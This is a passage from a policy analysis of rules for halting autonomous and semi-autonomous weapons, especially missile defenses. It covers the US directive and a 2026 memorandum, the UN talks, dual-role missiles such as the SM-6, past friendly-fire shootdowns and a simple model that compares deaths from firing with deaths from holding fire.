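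The 2023 revision of the directive came closest to recognizing the harm of a false halt in how it defined failure. It explained that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean "never engaging targets". This gives a commander grounds for leaving a defense on despite some risk of error. But the policy defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against the wrong target. If a gun is left on standby and a missile hits the ship, that doesn't count as one, and the directive doesn't specifically require anyone to measure how often this happens.

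The definitions also let an operator approve many targets at once without full automation. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and the computer may then decide the order and timing of the shots. If a group of incoming missiles also qualifies, one approval could cover a whole raid, and operators would have far fewer approvals to make in a saturation attack. But one careless approval would also cover any friendly aircraft that the computer had put in the group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for leaving unclear how tightly operators must define such a group.

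### The missing lost-link rule

In 2012, the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets if communications failed or became unreliable. They could still engage targets that an authorized operator had already selected. The rule never applied to Patriot batteries or ships' Phalanx guns, which have crews on site.

The 2023 version has no such rule, though its definitions partly have the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets an operator has chosen. If its designers intended it to find new targets after losing contact, it would have an autonomous mode and would need either the senior review or another exemption. The Pentagon also lists degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

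The Pentagon's directive leaves a gap for networked defenses. The Pentagon calls a weapon operator-supervised if it is designed to let operators intervene, and a broken link doesn't change the design. A launcher that protects a distant base could therefore have been properly exempt when the military fielded it, yet be impossible to halt if its link fails during a raid. Outside its set limits, the launcher must stop or ask for input, so without a link it must stop. Inside those limits, the directive doesn't settle whether it should hold fire or keep engaging.

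Commanders can fill this gap with their own orders, and may already have issued classified ones that do. A public rule would still help, because procurement officials need to know, before they buy a launcher, whether to pay for a second link or station a soldier next to it.

### The update that the White House ordered

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated directive and told him to review it every year. A letter from Senator Gallego (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it could have issued one quietly. In April it revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees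 Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2023 directive is therefore the best public guide to the current rules, but it may not be complete.

The memorandum bars any company or adversary from being able to block, disable or secretly alter AI that the armed forces rely on, whether in a missile defense or an attack drone. It doesn't restrict the officers and crews who operate a weapon. The White House also wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Halting a weapon is an obvious corrective action, so an update that made defenses impossible for their operators to stop would conflict with the memorandum that called for it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the chain of command, not with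 outside regulators.

Senator Gallego worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or reduce the power of commanders and operators to use their own judgment. Gallego's office published his questions to Hegseth, including how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq are a good reason to ask that about defensive weapons in particular.

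The revised targeting doctrine could matter as much as the directive. It predicts that the military will move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Patriot already works roughly this way in automatic mode. If attack weapons come to work this way, an operator's ability to halt them will be the main human check on them too, so an easy halt will become more important for offense. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so the doctrine may describe a possible future more than current practice.

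Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026 puts pressure on people who hold back a defense. He told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force that coordinates drone defense, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote.

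As Vincent describes it, the memo is mostly about buying and fielding equipment faster. She mentions no change in who may fire or who may order a crew to stop. The new reports could still influence those decisions, because only an officer who refuses a request now creates a record of having taken a risk.

Such a record could be useful because it would show where defenses are being held back. But it would label every refusal a risk of inaction, even when refusing was correct. If officers refused 100 requests and 95 of the drones turned out to belong to hobbyists or other American units, the log would list 100 risks of inaction and no avoided mistakes. Recording what each drone turned out to be would make it possible to compare how often refusals let a threat through with how often they prevented a mistaken shot.

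Hegseth is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programs under one headquarters by October 2027. The milestones described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cover a commander, careers in robotics and talks with Congress, but not who may stop a weapon.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants states to ban weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Most air and missile defenses would be restricted, because crews aim them at objects. A defense that repeatedly mistook friendly jets for missiles might count as unpredictable and be banned.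 The categories depend on what a weapon does, regardless of whether it is used for defense.

Governments are negotiating possible measures on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) is a working draft, dated 18 December, by a group of government experts. One proposed measure would require states to ensure that these weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or have a mechanism that makes them destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. It sets no separate standard for defensive weapons.

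The words "and/or" weaken the clause as a rule for halting weapons. A state could satisfy it with an interceptor that self-destructs when it finds no target, even if no crew member could stop the launch. Self-destruction would protect people on the ground from an unexploded warhead, but not an airliner that the interceptor had mistaken for a target.

Other measures in the draft could stop a defense more often than the deactivation clause would. States would have to limit how many engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. If a commander set the limit at 20 and 100 rockets arrived, the weapon would stop with 80 still on their way unless somebody raised the limit in time. A sensible commander would avoid this false halt by setting a much higher limit. The draft also includes restricting a weapon to a defined perimeter, which would be easy for a battery at an air base and much harder for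 an interceptor in orbit.

The expert group would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. That might prohibit software from switching Golden Dome to automatic fire, depending on whether negotiators treat the firing mode as a mission parameter.

Some governments want to limit what language about human judgment and control requires of them. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey told the group that such references create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Its delegation also referred to autonomous functions for self-protection within limits that a person has authorized. This falls short of a formal exception for defense, but one might develop from it.

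The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without setting any standard for halting weapons, so the "timely" deactivation clause remains only a proposal. Anews reports that the countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

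### What a defensive exception could look like

A government or a group of negotiators that wanted to treat defenses differently could write the exception in several ways, with very different effects on halts:

- Lighter approval, as in the US directive. The weapon reaches the field with fewer signatures, and crews must still be able to stop it.
- A narrower definition. If a treaty's definition of autonomous weapons left out missile defenses, none of its duties would apply to them. Just Security notes that governments still disagree about how to define these weapons, so an exception could enter this way with little debate about halts.
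- An exemption from the deactivation duty alone. States could then field a defense that nobody can stop, while other limits, such as the one on area, would remain.
- A separate halt standard. Crews could still stop a single engagement at once, but halting a whole network would need more authority.

Supporters of an exception can point out that the existing rules mostly address harm from firing. The US definition of an unintended engagement covers a shot at a friendly jet but not a warhead that a halted battery let through. A cap on the number of engagements makes sense for a drone hunting tanks, because the drone can resume its search after a person checks the results. But the same cap could stop an air defense system halfway through a raid. The US experience also gives negotiators a starting category, limited by target and kind of attack.

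The shootdowns are the main evidence against a broader exception for defensive weapons. The Patriot crews in Iraq, the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg, and, by Iran's account, the operator who shot down Flight 752 all believed they were firing in defense. An exception that applied whenever a crew thought it was under attack would have covered all these cases, even though somebody needed to stop the shot. It would be dangerous when an honest crew had bad data as well as when a state was looking for a loophole, and the loophole would be wider for weapons that can also attack.

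Such an exception would not have helped the ships whose defenses stayed idle either, because freeing a state from the duty to provide an off switch doesn't make its crews turn the weapons on. Nobody has reported that a treaty or a policy on autonomous weapons required the crews of Stark or Hanit to leave their weapons on standby. People on board or their commanders chose those settings, years before Directive 3000.09 existed.

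The case for treating defensive weapons differently is stronger for the caps and lost-link rules than for the requirement to provide a way to halt them. Negotiators could let a crew operate without a cap on defensive engagements as long as someone at the weapon can stop it. They could also define "timely" by the engagement window, so that a crew with a minute must be able to stop the first interceptor and a crew with five seconds must be able to stop at least the next one.

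## Weapons that both defend and attack

A government that wants separate halt rules for defensive weapons must be able to identify them. An Iron Dome battery is easy to classify because it only defends. Dual-role systems, which are weapons, launchers and networks that can serve both defense and attack, are much harder to classify. For example, the US Navy has a missile that can shoot down a cruise missile or sink a ship, and the crew may choose between those uses minutes before launch.

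### One missile for aircraft, missiles and ships

The SM-6 began as a longer-range version of the SM-2, the missile that Vincennes and Gettysburg fired. CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)* lists its roles as shooting down aircraft, stopping ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and attacking ships. In December 2023 the destroyer USS Laboon fired several at Houthi ballistic missiles in the Red Sea, according to the Vietnamese national radio report *Mỹ thử nghiệm đánh chìm tàu chiến* (VOV, 2026). American fighters now carry an air-to-air version.

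In January 2016 the Navy used an SM-6 missile to sink the Reuben James, a retired American frigate, off Hawaii, as described in Breaking Defense's *Anti-Aircraft Missile Sinks Ship* (2016). The following month Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said the Navy was modifying the missile so that "in addition to missile defense, it can also target enemy ships". USNI News' *SecDef Carter Confirms Navy Developing Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile for Cruisers, Destroyers* (2016) gives its top speed as Mach 3.5 and its range against ships as more than 200 nautical miles.

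Accounts differ on how much the missile has to change. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, claims in *One missile, many missions* (2016) that new missions come "through software upgrades only". According to a blog post, Mostly Missile Defense's *The Sea-Based Terminal Program and the SM-6 Dual Interceptors* (2016), an upgraded version called Block IA also has new guidance hardware, including GPS, for attacks on ships and land targets. Software seems to be enough for some attacks. The U.S. Navy's *SM-6 Test Displays Range and Versatility* (2017) describes tests of the older Block I with software that covered aircraft, ballistic missiles and ships. With that software, the crew can use an interceptor against a ship by choosing a different target.

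Launchers also mix the two roles. American destroyers keep interceptors and Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles for attack, in the same rows of vertical launch cells. A Japanese destroyer fired its country's first Tomahawk in July 2026, according to Newdick's *Japan Has Officially Joined The Tomahawk Cruise Missile Club* (2026). On land, the US Army's Typhon launcher fires both the SM-6 and the Tomahawk. The Vanguard USA's *Army Europe Typhon battery fired first Tomahawk on Sept. 28* (2026) covers the first Tomahawk launch by a battery assigned to Europe, which took place in California. The battery's unit has the job of breaking through an enemy's defensive networks and sinking ships, according to Lariosa's *U.S. Army Anti-A2/AD, Maritime Strike Unit Fires Tomahawk Missile* (2026). The Navy buys the SM-6 mainly for defense, so the missile's main job depends on who owns the launcher.

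Since 2022, Russia has fired large numbers of S-300 missiles, which Soviet engineers designed to shoot down aircraft, at ground targets in and around Ukrainian cities such as Kharkiv, Mykolaiv and Zaporizhzhia. The missiles are inaccurate when used this way, which increases the danger to people living near the targets.

Golden Dome's orbital interceptors might also be able to hit satellites. In February 2008 the cruiser USS Lake Erie destroyed a failing American spy satellite with a modified SM-3, an interceptor built to hit ballistic missiles in space. A satellite is in some ways an easier target than a rising missile, because its path is predictable and the attacker can choose when to strike. But a seeker designed to find a burning rocket may detect a cold satellite poorly, and the Pentagon has not published the interceptors' designs.

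### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the day after the drone attack on Port Shuaiba, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six people aboard ejected and survived. According to US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

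Many people took "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's editorial director wrote in *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) that the consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, and linked the shootdown to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

Other reporters already suspected a fighter jet. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. By 3 March, surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a heat-seeking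 missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that the damage to one jet fits an air-to-air missile, though TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report.

The US military has not publicly confirmed who fired. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, attributes the losses to friendly fire without naming a shooter. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, calls the account of a single F/A-18 uncorroborated. He reports that three men said on Iranian state television in June that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis. Iran has reason to claim credit, but the American statement does mention Iranian aircraft.

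Even if the reports about the F/A-18 are right, the phrase "air defenses" was accurate, because air defense is a mission that fighter pilots carry out alongside missile batteries. No public account suggests that a computer decided to fire, so the incident isn't evidence that automated weapons are dangerous. It also isn't evidence that computers are more trustworthy than pilots, because nobody has published a full explanation of the mistake.

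The incident does matter for deciding which weapons a halt rule should cover. A rule written for automated ground defenses would not have covered the F/A-18, although its pilot was doing the same job. The former pilot said an air defense pilot should query the other aircraft's transponder, identify it by sight if no friendly reply comes back, and attack only if it shows hostile intent. If one jet did fire all three missiles, an order to stop after the first might have saved the other two F-15Es. The public accounts don't give the time between shots, so it is unclear whether there was time for such an order.

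### Four ways to draw the line

Suppose an American destroyer plans to attack an enemy frigate in ten minutes with four anti-ship Tomahawks and two SM-6s. Its radar then detects four missiles that will reach the destroyer in one minute. At that moment, a technician reports that the target-identification software has just labeled an oil tanker as a warship. The attack and the defense both use that software.

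The sensible response is to stop the attack and continue the defense. The frigate will probably still be within reach after an hour of checks, but the defenders can't delay intercepting the incoming missiles.

Now suppose the Navy has two halt rules. Under the easy rule, any officer on watch can stop the firing immediately. Under the strict rule, the captain and a second officer must agree, which they are unlikely to do within a minute. The technician's supervisor orders all firing to stop. The effect of that order depends on how the Navy decides which rule covers which weapon.

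| What decides the rule | Attack on the frigate | Defense against the four missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, if the ship counts as a defender | Goes ahead | Continues |
| Platform, if the ship counts as an attacker | Stops | Stops |
| Munition | The Tomahawks stop and the SM-6s go ahead | Continues |
| Type of target | Stops | Continues |
| Mission that the captain has declared | Stops | Continues only if the captain has already declared a defense |

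Sorting weapons by platform is simple. Crews know the rule before a raid begins, and an outside inspector could check it. But classifying the destroyer as either defensive or offensive gives the wrong result. The Navy could classify each mount separately, which would let the Phalanx gun count as defensive, although recent versions can also fire at small boats. That would not help with the vertical launcher, where a Tomahawk may sit in the cell next to an SM-6. A platform rule would also have classified Russia's S-300 batteries as defensive, making them hard to halt while they were firing at Ukrainian cities.

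A rule based on the munition works as long as each missile has one job, but the SM-6 both defends and attacks. If the Navy classified it as an attack weapon, one officer could halt its use while a ballistic missile was falling toward the ship. Taking every dual-role missile off the protected list might also leave very little on it. Shephard Media's *SM-6 engages surface target* quotes Raytheon referring, after the 2016 test, to the SM-2 family's "legacy" ability to attack ships.

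The shortage of SM-6s is another reason to keep attacks with them easy to halt. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Orders $25 Billion Worth of Missile Interceptors* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of its most advanced interceptors, which include the SM-6, since June 2025. If the destroyer halts its attack, it also keeps two more SM-6s to use against incoming missiles.

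A rule based on the type of target works for the destroyer, because firing at a ship counts as an attack and firing at an incoming missile counts as defense, whichever missile the crew uses. US policy already uses a similar test to determine which defenses can skip the senior review. The test would also work for orbital interceptors, since firing at a rising missile would be defense and firing at a satellite would be an attack.

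Software usually decides what the target is, so a software error can put a shot under the wrong rule. The destroyer's fault doesn't matter here, because a tanker and a warship are both ships and the easy rule covers a shot at either. If the software had instead labeled a returning American jet as a missile, the strict rule would have made the shot at the jet harder to halt. The Patriot computer in Kuwait made that kind of error in 2003, when it labeled the Tornado as a missile.

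Instead of relying on the label, the Navy could measure whether an object is in the air, whether it is approaching, and how soon it will arrive. For example, the strict rule might apply only to objects less than two minutes away. This would exclude a patrol plane beyond the horizon, which an SM-6 can reach with targeting data from another ship or an aircraft, according to Mostly Missile Defense. But these measurements don't show whether an object is friendly or hostile. The strict rule would have covered the shot at Iran Air 655, which was just under two minutes' flight from Vincennes when Captain Rogers turned his firing key.

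Letting a commander declare the mission is the only one of the four methods that deals well with the Kuwaiti F/A-18. One declaration could cover both a missile battery and a fighter patrolling above it, and it leaves a record of who called the operation defensive. However, the destroyer's captain has spent the past hour preparing an attack and has one minute to declare a defense while running it.

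The captain could declare in advance that any shot at an incoming missile counts as defense. This would be a rule based on the target and authorized by a commander, and it may be the best version available. The strict rule on halting would apply only when the target is in the air and close, and only in an area and period for which a commander has declared a defense. Everything else would stay easy to halt, including the defenses of a ship whose commander had made no declaration before the first missile appeared.

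### Calling an attack a defense

If defenses are harder to halt than attacks, commanders have a reason to describe their attacks as defense. They can do so honestly, because destroying a launcher before it fires protects the same people as shooting down its missile afterward.

Governments already describe weapons with broader uses as defensive. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that the United States has space control weapons in orbit "capable of defending the joint force". Disabling an enemy satellite that guides missiles would defend American troops, but it would also be an attack. If defending troops were enough to qualify, the strict rule could protect almost any weapon the Pentagon owns.

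The best remedy is to define defense as firing only on something already in flight toward the people or equipment being protected. Attacking a launcher on the ground would never qualify, whatever the commander called the operation, and neither would firing S-300s at a city.

This definition excludes some urgent shots. Suppose satellites show an enemy crew raising a missile that will be ready in 15 minutes, and an officer halts the strike on it for an hour to check the target. The missile will be gone by then, so the halt is as irreversible as one that stops an interceptor. But 15 minutes is long enough for the captain to overrule a mistaken halt, while the captain of a ship one minute from impact may not have time.

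Investigators could discourage false labels by comparing the commander's declaration with the radar recording. But they would do this after the shot, and armed forces usually keep such recordings secret.

### One radar for both jobs

The destroyer uses the same radar and computers to attack the frigate and to defend itself. The Navy may write separate halt orders for attack and defense, but they are of little use if the only way to deal with the fault is to take the shared software offline. If restarting it takes three minutes, all four missiles will arrive before it is running again.

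This dependence can extend to other ships. An SM-6 that flies beyond its own ship's horizon needs tracking data from somewhere else, and in the 2016 test a second destroyer acted as an assist ship. If the crew of one destroyer suspects a fault in its attack software and cuts its data link, another destroyer may lose its chance to hit a cruise missile that only the first could see. The officer who cut the link may not know that any other ship was relying on it.

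Engineers can reduce the problem by designing the halt to block launch orders while the shared equipment keeps running. One control would block launches against ships and land targets, and another would block launches against objects in the air. Aegis is a reasonable place to start because its crews already write separate rules for different kinds of target.

The defense would then keep using software that the crew has reason to distrust. The crew could let the computer fire only at very fast, very low tracks and check everything else by hand. That might be manageable with four missiles but would not be with forty. A second identification program would help only if it used different data, for the same reason that the Patriot crews' agreement in 2003 was such weak evidence.

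Attack and defense can also need opposite settings at the same time. Another ship might mistake a Tomahawk leaving the destroyer for an enemy cruise missile, since both fly low. Friendly jets returning from a strike are at similar risk, as the Gettysburg shootdown showed. To protect them, commanders may have to halt part of the defense, for instance along one corridor for ten minutes. A strict rule against halting defenses would make that harder and the fleet's own attacks more dangerous. Commanders could plan and approve corridors before a strike, but plans can change mid-operation, as they did on the night of the shootdown in the Red Sea.

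### Settings left over from an earlier mission

A destroyer may shoot down missiles at night under the strict rule and protect returning strike jets the next morning. If nobody changes the rule in between, an officer who recognizes a friendly jet on the screen will need two people's agreement to save it. If the easy rule is then left in place after the morning, one confused person could stop the ship's defense that night.

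In Hawley's account, automatic mode was a leftover setting of this kind when a Patriot battery shot down Nathan White's F/A-18 in 2003.

Habits from strike training can also carry over to air defense. The Typhon battery that fired the Tomahawk in September had just finished a five-week course with the Navy and Lockheed Martin, the launcher's manufacturer, according to The Vanguard USA. Its soldiers are preparing for planned strikes, in which waiting for approval is normal. If commanders one day used the battery's SM-6s against incoming aircraft, a crew in the habit of waiting could lose much of the time it has to engage them.

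An expiry time would limit how long an old setting lasts. The strict rule could lapse after six hours, or whenever the unit receives a new mission, unless a commander renews it. But it might lapse in the middle of a raid. Software could delay the expiry while the screen shows incoming missiles, but if those tracks are false, the delay would keep the strict rule in force when officers need to stop the firing.

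Showing the current rule on every console would be cheaper and cause no gaps. It would also help a new watch team that takes over during a quiet spell. But it depends on people looking at the display, and the adviser on Vincennes failed to look at the airliner's altitude.

### An enemy who cannot tell which rule applies

Enemy governments can sometimes see a launcher, but they can't see the halt rule its crew follows, and they may struggle to find out what the launcher holds. In 2016 the United States opened a missile defense site in Romania that uses the same type of vertical launcher as its destroyers. Russia complained that the site could fire Tomahawks, which a 1987 treaty banned on land. American officials replied that the site lacked the equipment and software to do so. In August 2019, weeks after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from the same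 type of launcher in California. The test did not prove that the Romanian site could do the same, but it gave Russia more reason to doubt American assurances.

A halt rule is harder to verify than a missile, since it may exist only in written orders or a line of software. An enemy who suspects that a launcher is ready to attack and hard to stop has a reason to destroy it early in a crisis. Orbital interceptors raise the same problem, because a country whose satellites pass near them can't tell whether their operators have set them to hit missiles or satellites, or whether anyone could stop them quickly after a mistake.

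A missile in flight can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the destroyer fires an SM-6 at a drone flying between it and the enemy frigate. If the ships are 100 nautical miles apart, a missile at top speed could reach the frigate in about three minutes. For some of that time, the frigate's crew may not know whether they are the target, and they may fire back before they find out. An easy way to halt the destroyer's weapons would not reassure the frigate's crew, because they cannot know that anyone is using it.

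Physical separation is the most convincing remedy. A country could put interceptors in launchers too small to hold a Tomahawk and let inspectors measure them. Navies would resist this, because space on a ship is limited and mixed loads make better use of it. CSIS lists flexibility in loading ships among the SM-6's advantages. If the launchers were large enough for SM-6s, they could still be used to sink ships.

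Governments could also publish their halt rules, which would reassure an enemy but make an attack easier. The enemy could fake a friendly aircraft's signals if one officer can stop the ship's defense, or send decoys if a halt takes two officers and a minute.

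## When a halt costs more lives than it saves

Making a defense easier to halt prevents some wrongful engagements but lets some real attacks through. To decide how easy halting should be, a commander has to compare the deaths from each kind of error, both in past cases and when a crew has a new track on its screen.

### Deaths from firing and from holding fire

The comparison should also include Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk, a Soviet-designed missile system, destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. A Buk battery normally has a search radar and a command vehicle, but *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes a launcher vehicle working alone in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Its crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region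 in the previous four weeks but had kept the airspace open to airliners.

| Case | Who could halt the weapon | Time to decide | What a halt covered, or could have covered | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | The captain and the tactical action officer | About four minutes after the jet turned toward the ship | Automatic fire by the close-in gun | Up to 37, from not firing |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The captain and the commander in Bahrain | Under four minutes | One engagement | 290, from firing |
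| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The battery's crew | About a minute | One engagement | 2, from firing |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | The tactical director and the crews | Seconds after the order to ready the launchers | The launchers, while the computer stayed in automatic mode | 1, from firing |
| INS Hanit, 2006 | The captain, or the officer who used standby | Not reported | The ship's missile defenses | 4, from not firing |
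| Flight 17, 2014 | The launcher's crew | Not reported | One engagement | 298, from firing |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator, and his commanders if the link had worked | At least 20 seconds | One engagement | 176, from firing |
| Iron Dome and the F-15, 2021 | The battery's crew | Seconds | One interceptor in flight | None |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain and the strike group's commanders | About a minute between the two shots | One engagement at a time | None |

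Firing killed 767 people in these cases, 764 of them on three airliners, and holding fire killed at most 41. Without the airliners, firing killed three, so whether a halt saves lives overall depends mostly on whether civilian traffic is in range.

These totals can't show whether halts should be easier or harder, because they leave out the people defenses saved by shooting down real missiles and the many uncounted cases in which crews held fire, rightly or wrongly.

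### The break-even point for one engagement

Suppose a crew has one track on its screen and must either fire or halt. Five quantities determine which choice kills fewer people on average:

- p is the chance that the target is hostile.
- q is the chance that the interceptor stops a hostile target.
- L is the number of people who die if a hostile target gets through.
- k is the chance that the interceptor hits a harmless target.
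- W is the number of people who die if it does.

If the crew halts, the expected number of deaths is pL. If it fires, the expected number is p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)kW, because some hostile targets get through anyway and some harmless ones are hit. Halting is better when the first number is smaller. After p(1 − q)L is subtracted from both sides, the condition becomes

pqL < (1 − p)kW.

The left side is the number of lives that firing would save, and the right side is the number it would take. Solving for p gives the break-even rule. Halting is better when

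p < kW / (kW + qL).

If the interceptor is equally likely to hit either kind of target, k and q cancel out. The 95 percent threshold for Flight 752 rests on this assumption, as does the table, which shows how sure a crew must be that a target is hostile before firing saves lives.

| Deaths if a hostile weapon gets through | Two-seat fighter | Airliner carrying 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as on Hanit | 33% | 97% |
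| 20 | 9% | 88% |
| 37, as on Stark | 5% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 13% |

Under the rule, when 20 lives are at stake on the ground, a crew should fire at a possible enemy fighter even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is friendly. That is hard to accept, and no air force would fly for long near a battery that followed the rule.

A crew must base W on what the target would be if it were not hostile. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes thought he was facing an F-14, which carries two people, but the most likely alternative was an airliner. With 290 people aboard the airliner and a possible loss like the Stark's, he would have needed to be about 89 percent sure that the target was hostile. Apart from the false reports of an F-14 code and a descent, the evidence fitted an airliner just as well.

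The chance that a defense stops a missile, q, is often uncertain. According to official figures for the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional committee put the figure below 9 percent, according to Bode and Watts. Suppose Patriot has a 90 percent chance of hitting a friendly two-seat jet whose crew isn't expecting an attack, and a missile that gets through would kill 20 people. Firing then saves more lives than it takes only if the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 10 percent using the Saudi figure, 18 percent using the Israeli one, and at least 50 percent using the committee's. A defense that seldom stops missiles should therefore be easier to halt, because halting it gives up little protection.

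### Waiting instead of halting

Crews can also wait and check. Let c be the chance that the check reveals a harmless target in time, and d the amount by which the delay lowers the interceptor's chance of stopping a hostile one. If the check never mistakes a hostile target for a harmless one, waiting is better than firing at once when

p < ckW / (ckW + dL).

Suppose the interceptor hits either kind of target 80 percent of the time. A ten-second check would identify half of all friendly jets but lower the interceptor's chance of hitting a real missile to 70 percent. With two people in the jet and 20 at risk on the ground, waiting is better than firing at once whenever p, the chance that the target is a missile, is below 29 percent. A full halt is better than firing at once only when p is below 9 percent. Between 9 and 29 percent, a brief pause would therefore reduce expected deaths even though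 abandoning the shot would increase them.

In the 1990s Patriot simulation, d was close to zero, so waiting was better at almost any value of p. A wait that uses up the whole engagement window has the same effect as a full halt, so d equals q. A 60-second wait would have used up the whole window for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Halting a whole area

A halt on a whole area stops fire at targets that nobody has seen yet, so the number of deaths it causes depends on how often missiles arrive. If six missiles an hour are heading for a city, a ten-minute halt leaves one of them undefended on average. If the defense normally stops 90 percent of missiles and each one that lands kills 20 people, the halt causes 18 more deaths on average.

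To make up for the deaths it allows, the halt must prevent at least 18 deaths from wrongful engagements in the same ten minutes. If the defense hits 90 percent of the harmless aircraft it fires at, expected deaths without the halt would reach 18 if it fired at ten two-seat fighters, or if it had a 13 percent chance of firing at one airliner carrying 150 people. Ten fighters is a lot but not unthinkable, since one Patriot battery in Iraq had fifteen false missile tracks at once.

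The number of missiles that arrive during a halt can differ widely from the average of one. If they arrive at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none comes during the halt and a 26 percent chance that at least two do. If the enemy fires all six together once an hour, a halt has a five in six chance of missing the salvo and a one in six chance of leaving the city undefended against all of it. A commander who has ordered several halts without harm may therefore underestimate the danger of the next one.

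The same rule applies to an area halt if p is the share of real threats among everything the defense would fire at. For Patriot in 2003, that share was nine in eleven, far above the break-even point for military jets. But that figure combines two very different groups. Nine of the ten targets that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were real, while the only one they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but it supports halting only engagements in that category rather than the whole system.

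### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only the deaths caused by halting a defense, although halting an attack can also cause deaths. Suppose an enemy launcher fires two missiles an hour at a town, the town's defense stops 90 percent of them, and each one that lands kills 20 people. Delaying a strike on the launcher by an hour would then lead to four deaths on average, or 40 if the town had no defense. Delaying the strike still often causes fewer deaths than halting the defense, but the stop-launch asymmetry rests on the assumption that delaying an attack does almost no harm.

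An enemy who learns of the ten-minute halt can fire all six of the hour's missiles during it, which raises the expected loss from 18 lives to 108. An enemy can also exploit the break-even rule. If a crew always holds fire when p is below 88 percent, an attacker needs to create only a little doubt, for example by sending a cruise missile along an airline route, and the crew will let the missile through.

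The most serious omission is that p, the chance that a target is a real missile, usually comes from the machine the crew is supposed to be checking. Patriot's computer displayed a symbol for a missile, without a probability. The chance that the symbol was correct depended on how many friendly aircraft were flying. If the software mislabeled one flight in 10,000, the coalition's 41,000 sorties would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and p would have been about 69 percent. If it mislabeled one flight in 1,000, p would have been 18 percent, but the crew would have seen the same symbol.

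Designers also set a threshold when they choose what the computer will recognize as a target. Bode and Watts note that air defenses use broad criteria because exact ones would miss a missile flying slightly slower than expected or at a different angle. Broad criteria have the same effect as a low break-even point. The British investigators thought Patriot's criteria were too broad for Iraq. Designers had set that trade-off years earlier, without knowing how many friendly jets would be overhead.

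### Operators who cannot do the supervising

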